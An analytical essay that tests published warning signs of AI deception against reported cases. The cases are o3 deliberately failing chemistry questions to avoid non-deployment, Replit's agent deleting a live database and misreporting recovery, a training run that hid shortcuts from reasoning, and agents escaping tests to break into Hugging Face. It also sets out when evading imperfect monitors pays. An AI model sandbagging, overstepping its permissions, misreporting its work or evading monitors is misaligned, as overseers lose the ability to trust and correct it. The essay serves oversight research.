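Christiano, Shah and Hubinger described most of their signs of deception in a sentence or two, to support an argument. None of them said who should judge whether a sign had appeared, or how people should respond. The table therefore covers the other three of the five questions, and also lists the words in each sign that a judge would find hardest to apply.

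| Sign | What behaviour? | In what system and setting? | Above what threshold? | Hardest words to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling lie | Says it doesn't know how to use a website that it could use | A personal assistant arranging a meeting | One false statement | It "could" if it "wanted" to |
| Hidden dust | Sweeps dust under the rug | A cleaning robot | One occasion | "Knowing full well" that the user would disapprove |
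| Embezzlement | Takes a company's money | An AI in charge of the company | Comparable to a crime | "Embezzles" |
| Ponzi scheme | Runs a scheme its designers would not endorse | Any AI system | Comparable to a crime | "It knows" what the scheme is |
| Covered-up failure | Fails in a way that looks like malice, then hides the failure | Any AI system | "Large scales" | "Cover up" |
| Hubinger's definition | Does harm through deception while evading detection | A deployed model | "Obvious" harm | "Actively trying" |

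Most rows describe fairly concrete behaviour. A judge could find the dust by lifting the rug, and an auditor could trace missing money or show that a fund was paying old investors with new investors' deposits. The designers could also say whether they endorsed the scheme, although they would have a reason to deny it once it collapsed.

Embezzlement normally implies dishonest intent, which courts infer from experience of how people behave. The sign is therefore harder to apply to an AI, although it looks like the most precise one because courts deal with it all the time. An AI in charge of a company might move money into the wrong account because it misread an instruction, then produce false accounts because it had learned to make the totals match. The auditor's evidence could be the same as if the AI had embezzled the money intentionally.

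### What a judge would need to know

Shah put "could" and "wanted" in quotation marks, so he probably saw that they were awkward words to use about software. "Could" is easier to test. If the assistant books a meeting on the website for another user, or after a firmer request, it was able to use the website. If every request fails, the question stays open, because one that nobody has tried might work.

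The word "wanted" is harder to apply. In Shah's story, the assistant insists on email because it has always arranged meetings that way. The judge would see the same false sentence whether the assistant had a goal that email served or its training had made both email and the excuse likely.

"Knowing full well" could mean that the robot has information about its owner's wishes, or that it uses that information while it sweeps. A judge could ask the robot whether its owner would mind dust under the rug, but a correct answer would establish only that it has the information. Kevin Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that language models might show a good understanding of safety rules when asked about them, yet fail to apply them just before an unauthorised attack.

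Baum attributes this to the way developers reward agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer. In his analysis, an agent earns a reward for completing a task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. Suppose the reward is R and the penalty is c. The agent completes the task with probability v if it breaks the rule and h if it doesn't, and the monitor catches a violation with probability q. Breaking the rule then pays better on average when

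vR − qc > hR

If the reward is 10, the penalty is 20, and the chances of success are 90 per cent with a violation and 40 per cent without, the agent does better on average by breaking the rule when 9 − 20q > 4, that is, when the monitor catches fewer than a quarter of violations. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why training could produce an agent that breaks rules mainly where it isn't monitored. Such an agent would behave much like Shah's robot, whether or not it represented anyone's disapproval at the time.

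The difference may not matter much to someone deciding whether to keep the robot, but it matters to a judge because Shah's wording makes the knowledge part of the sign.

### Tests on OpenAI's models

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, one of the larger laboratory studies. They looked for "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They put OpenAI's models in invented situations that gave them an incentive to do this, then trained them to reason about a set of rules against it before acting.

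After this training, the share of tests in which o3 took covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. For the smaller o4-mini, it fell from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent. The trained models also wrote more often that they were probably being tested. This accounts for some of the fall, so the rates might be higher when a model sees no sign of a test.

In one test, o3 had to answer chemistry questions after learning from a document that developers would not deploy a model that did too well on them. In its written reasoning, it concluded that it should get some wrong on purpose in order to survive. It concealed its real ability from the people who would use the score.

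The test clearly meets the scheduling sign if deliberately wrong answers count as a false claim of inability. The reasoning largely settles whether both awkward words apply, since it shows o3 choosing to fail and giving a reason. It is less clear whether the test meets the hidden-dust sign, because most judges would probably infer that o3 knew its developers would disapprove, but the sign's wording doesn't specify whether an inference is enough. The test clearly doesn't meet the other signs, since nobody lost money or invested in a fraud, the failure was confined to a test, and no deployed model did any harm.

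A model's written reasoning can show whether it takes account of what an overseer can see, which is what a judge of the dusty rug example would look for. In an excerpt published by Apollo Research, a model told not to use code considers whether anyone could know if it did. It reasons that "they will know because I'm executing code via functions" and decides to obey. This is very clear evidence that the model knows what an overseer can see, but it comes from a case without deception.

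*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* avoids the problem of deciding what a model knew about its overseer. It used test tasks on which cheating could succeed only if the model also took steps to evade oversight. After researchers trained models to cheat on tasks that involved no oversight, successful cheating on the test tasks rose from 23 to 50 per cent. All the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, so the rates are weak evidence of how often models would do this in ordinary use.

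Shah described the scheduling lie as a single event, so given enough use, a model that takes covert actions 0.4 per cent of the time would meet the sign just as one that does so 13 per cent of the time would. Rates can also change quickly. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A sign defined without a rate can't show whether such a change means the danger has passed.

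### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By Lemkin's account, he had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. It nevertheless deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it.

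The agent had also filled a database with about 4,000 invented people, and Lemkin accused it of covering up faults with fake data and false reports. When he asked about the deletion, it admitted it and wrote that it had panicked. It therefore mainly misreported the state of the program and the chance of recovery, rather than the deletion itself.

The model's confession is weak evidence about why it acted as it did, because a language model can write a plausible account of panic without access to the cause of its earlier actions. This model may not have known whether the database could be restored, and it may have invented people because it took the empty table for a fault to fix.

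*Why do models task game* gives some support to an explanation of this kind. The study examines models, mainly DeepSeek v4 Pro, that game a task instead of doing it properly. It also reports overconfidence when researchers ask about a command-line tool that doesn't exist. It suggests that a general tendency to bullshit might cause bad behaviour on different tasks, though it allows for another common cause, such as the developer's priorities. A model has little to gain from bluffing about an imaginary tool, so a judge would need to rule out the same habit before calling Replit's agent deceptive.

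The case clearly doesn't fit the embezzlement or Ponzi signs. It partly fits the scheduling lie, because the agent said that something was impossible when it wasn't, but the sign's wording doesn't make clear whether a statement based on a mistaken belief would count. Whether the case fits the hidden-dust sign is unclear for a similar reason. Lemkin's orders show that he would disapprove of the deletion, but nothing shows that the agent produced the fake data to keep him from finding a fault.

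It is unclear whether the incident counts as Christiano's covered-up failure, partly because "large scales" might or might not include one company's database. Hubinger's definition is the hardest to apply. Replit had released the agent and the harm was obvious, but deleting a database doesn't require deceiving anyone. The false reports may have wasted Lemkin's time, and he might have lost the data if he had believed it was gone. The incident would meet the definition only if the agent was actively trying to avoid detection and that attempt, rather than the deletion, caused the harm.

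### Shortcuts that went unmentioned

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a mistake in how Google trained a model. A penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model could avoid some of the penalty by taking a shortcut without mentioning it in that reasoning.

Google studied the effect in a small training run that was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Features of the model's solutions that suggested a shortcut became 26 per cent more common during training, while words related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less common in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

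The number of unmentioned shortcuts probably rose faster than their share. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the 26 per cent rise applies to all of them.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Unmentioned | 11 | 46 |

On these assumptions, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common, while mentioned ones became a tenth less common. Related words fell much more, by 61 per cent, perhaps because the model still mentioned many shortcuts but wrote less about them.

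Google also looked at a comparable run in which whatever assigned the reward could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty stopped the model from mentioning shortcuts in the other run. It is much weaker evidence of strategic deception, because training that penalizes certain words tends to remove them whether or not the model represents a reader who might be misled.

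Google could count the shortcuts because they were still visible in the solutions, but someone who read only the reasoning would have been misled. The case resembles the dust under the rug more than any other sign. Given how that sign is worded, the case meets it if the model knew that its developers would disapprove, but not if the model had merely lost the habit of writing certain words. We can't tell which happened, because the figures are consistent with both explanations.

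The run clearly shows none of the other signs. The model didn't say there was anything it couldn't do, and it handled no money. Nothing in the account suggests a large-scale failure that looked like malice, and a small training run doesn't meet Hubinger's requirement for a deployed model.

### Agents that left their test environments

In September 2026, Google disclosed that Gemini had escaped from testing, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed similar escapes. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

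OpenAI's case is the best documented. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) draws on an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents in separate environments used a shared message board to try to cheat on an evaluation, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face to look for the answers.

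Deception seems to have been secondary at most, since a break-in needn't mislead anyone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem and later attributed it to models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. OpenAI's August 2026 account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, also discusses difficult tasks that gave a model no safe way out.

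If the agents had submitted stolen answers as their own work, they would at least have created a misleading appearance, because their evaluators would have formed a false idea of their abilities. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) calls the escape secret, but it may have been secret only in the sense that nobody was paying attention. Jackson and Ford report that OpenAI missed several chances to spot the activity, beginning in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board. Poor monitoring may explain much of the delay in noticing it.

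Other tests provide better evidence of concealment. In *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, Moon (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed cases of models fabricating information and hiding from testers. Those cases shouldn't be confused with the break-in, since a model can do either without the other.

The break-in clearly does not meet the scheduling, embezzlement or Ponzi signs, because the agents took answers rather than money and there is no suggestion that they claimed to be unable to do something. It is unclear whether it meets the hidden dust sign, because the agents broke rules they appeared to understand but may not have hidden anything. The same doubt applies to Christiano's sign, although hundreds of agents attacking a company would surely satisfy "large scales" and look like malice. It is also unclear whether the break-in meets Hubinger's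 definition, because these models may not have been deployed and deception may not have caused any of the harm.

Putting the verdicts together shows which signs cause the trouble.

| Sign | OpenAI and Apollo Research tests | Replit | Google training run | Agents leaving tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling lie | Met | Undecided | Not met | Not met |
| Hidden dust | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
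| Embezzlement | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Ponzi scheme | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Covered-up failure | Not met | Undecided | Not met | Undecided |
| Hubinger's definition | Not met | Undecided | Not met | Undecided |

Nine of the 24 verdicts are undecided, and four of those concern the dust. The verdicts on embezzlement and Ponzi schemes were clear only because none of the four cases involved stolen money or an investment fund. If Replit's agent had emptied a bank account, a judge would have faced the same dispute about intent. Only one sign was clearly met, and that verdict depended on o3 writing down its reason. If a penalty like the one in Google's training run had taught o3 to leave such reasons out, that verdict would probably be undecided too.

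### Conditions written so that someone can judge them

Later writers have avoided some of these difficulties by specifying what someone would have to find. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the most effective questions was whether an evaluation group such as METR would find an AI able to replicate on its own and avoid being shut down.

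This question specifies the behaviour and who judges it. A positive answer doesn't require the AI to want to escape or to know that anyone would disapprove. The evaluator still has to choose the tests and decide how well an AI must do on them, but it can publish both before seeing any results. There is no agreed response to a positive answer, but the institute found that such an answer would lead sceptics to raise their estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 per cent.

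That change implies something about how strong they considered the evidence. In odds, the increase is

(0.01 / 0.99) / (0.001 / 0.999) ≈ 10

A sceptic whose estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent after the finding is treating it as about ten times more likely in a world that ends in catastrophe than in one that doesn't. They can also give the finding at most a 10 per cent chance of occurring, because that chance multiplied by 1 per cent can't exceed their present estimate of 0.1 per cent. A sceptic who thought the finding was more likely than that would have to start with a higher estimate or raise it less after the finding.

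The deadly or very costly warning shots in the same study would have moved sceptics only to 0.25 per cent, so they would have had less effect than the evaluator's finding, which harmed nobody. This may be because a disaster can have many causes, including people misusing AI, whereas the finding is directly about what an AI can do. Even so, 1 per cent is low, and some people who give that figure would not support drastic action.

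A finding that a system can keep copies of itself running against people's wishes isn't a sign of deception, though avoiding shutdown might require some. The agents that left OpenAI's test environment wouldn't automatically meet this criterion, since leaving a test doesn't demonstrate that ability.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a threshold much closer to deception. A model reaches the first of two "instrumental reasoning" levels when it understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google cannot rule out that it could seriously undermine human control. The framework suggests responding by automatically monitoring the model's written reasoning. A model reaches the second level when it could do the same even under that monitoring.

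Google assesses what a model could hide, not whether it has hidden anything or why. It can give the model set tasks, such as evading a monitor, and count how many it completes. Evaluators would not need to prove bad intent, and the results might warn people before a model deceives anyone in practice.

The threshold has weaknesses too. "Cannot rule out" leaves room for judgement by the company that wants to release the model. A model able to deceive its developers could also fail the tests on purpose, as o3 did with chemistry. Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon includes assessments of capability levels related to loss of control, and its chapter on weapons covers deliberate underperformance and whether the model recognises a test. Neither Shah's list nor Hubinger's definition required such checks.

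In its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic instead claimed that its model had only weak deception abilities on complex tasks, and supported this with three sets of tests. One of them, SHADE-Arena, gives a model an ordinary job and a secret harmful one, and measures whether it can complete both without a monitor noticing. A model that regularly succeeded would count against the claim. Anthropic acknowledged that it was not highly confident its tests had brought out the model's full abilities, and it separately considered whether deception could have distorted the results.

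The link between threshold and response is clearer for weapons than for deception. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* describes a model that may have reached Google's early warning threshold for helping people make weapons of mass destruction. Google had not finished assessing the risk but had already added precautions. An alert set below the real danger level gives people time to act while they are still unsure, as Etzioni hoped his canaries would.

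### What the older lists would have needed

The authors could have kept their examples and replaced the words about knowing and wanting with a comparison. For the scheduling lie, an evaluator could ask an assistant to use a website it had used successfully before. In half the trials the user would have no way to check what the assistant said, and in the other half the user would say that they could see the assistant's record of past bookings. Let f(hidden) be the share of unchecked trials with a false claim of inability, and f(visible) the share when the user can check. The evaluator would measure

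D = f(hidden) − f(visible)

If the assistant made the false claim in 40 of 100 hidden trials and 10 of 100 visible ones, D would be 0.30. Chance alone would very rarely produce so large a difference, because the standard error is only about

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 100 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 100) ≈ 0.06

A list could count the sign as met if D exceeded, say, 0.1 in a test that a second evaluator had repeated. A habit of making excuses would give a D near zero, because the assistant would make them whether or not the user could check them. A high D would show that the assistant's claims depend on what the user can find out. It wouldn't prove that the assistant represents the user's beliefs, since training could have produced a rule that depends on the same cue, but the judge could decide whether the sign was met without settling that question.

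The same approach would work for the dust swept under the rug and for Christiano's covered-up failures, if evaluators varied whether anyone would look under the rug or check the accounts. Google's figures can't be used to answer this question, because Google varied how the model was trained rather than what an overseer could see while it worked.

Hubinger's definition would instead have to specify whether "deployed" includes a model that reaches the internet during a test, how much loss is "obvious", and how to separate harm caused by deception from other harm. One possible way to separate them is to count only losses that people would have avoided if the model had reported its actions accurately. This rule would mostly exclude the deletion of Lemkin's database, because an accurate report afterwards could not have prevented it, but would include any loss that resulted from believing the data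 was gone.

Real incidents rarely come with hundreds of controlled trials. An evaluator can reproduce an incident only if the company has kept the version of the model, its instructions and a record of what it did. A useful list of warning signs would therefore have included a request that companies keep all three and give an outside evaluator access to them. Otherwise, only the company that released the model could judge whether a sign had appeared.

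A list of warning signs would also have needed to include a response. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* counts a warning shot as successful only if it leads to effective action. That is too strict for a definition of the sign itself, since a sign can correctly indicate danger even if nobody acts on it. But a list can at least specify an action in advance, such as keeping a model out of jobs that involve money until D has fallen below the threshold in tests the developers haven't seen.

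Writing all this out would have taken pages rather than a sentence, and Shah was only writing a forum comment. A detailed rule also gives developers something to train against. A company could lower D on scheduling websites without changing the same behaviour in its accounting software, so evaluators would have to keep changing the task while keeping the comparison the same.
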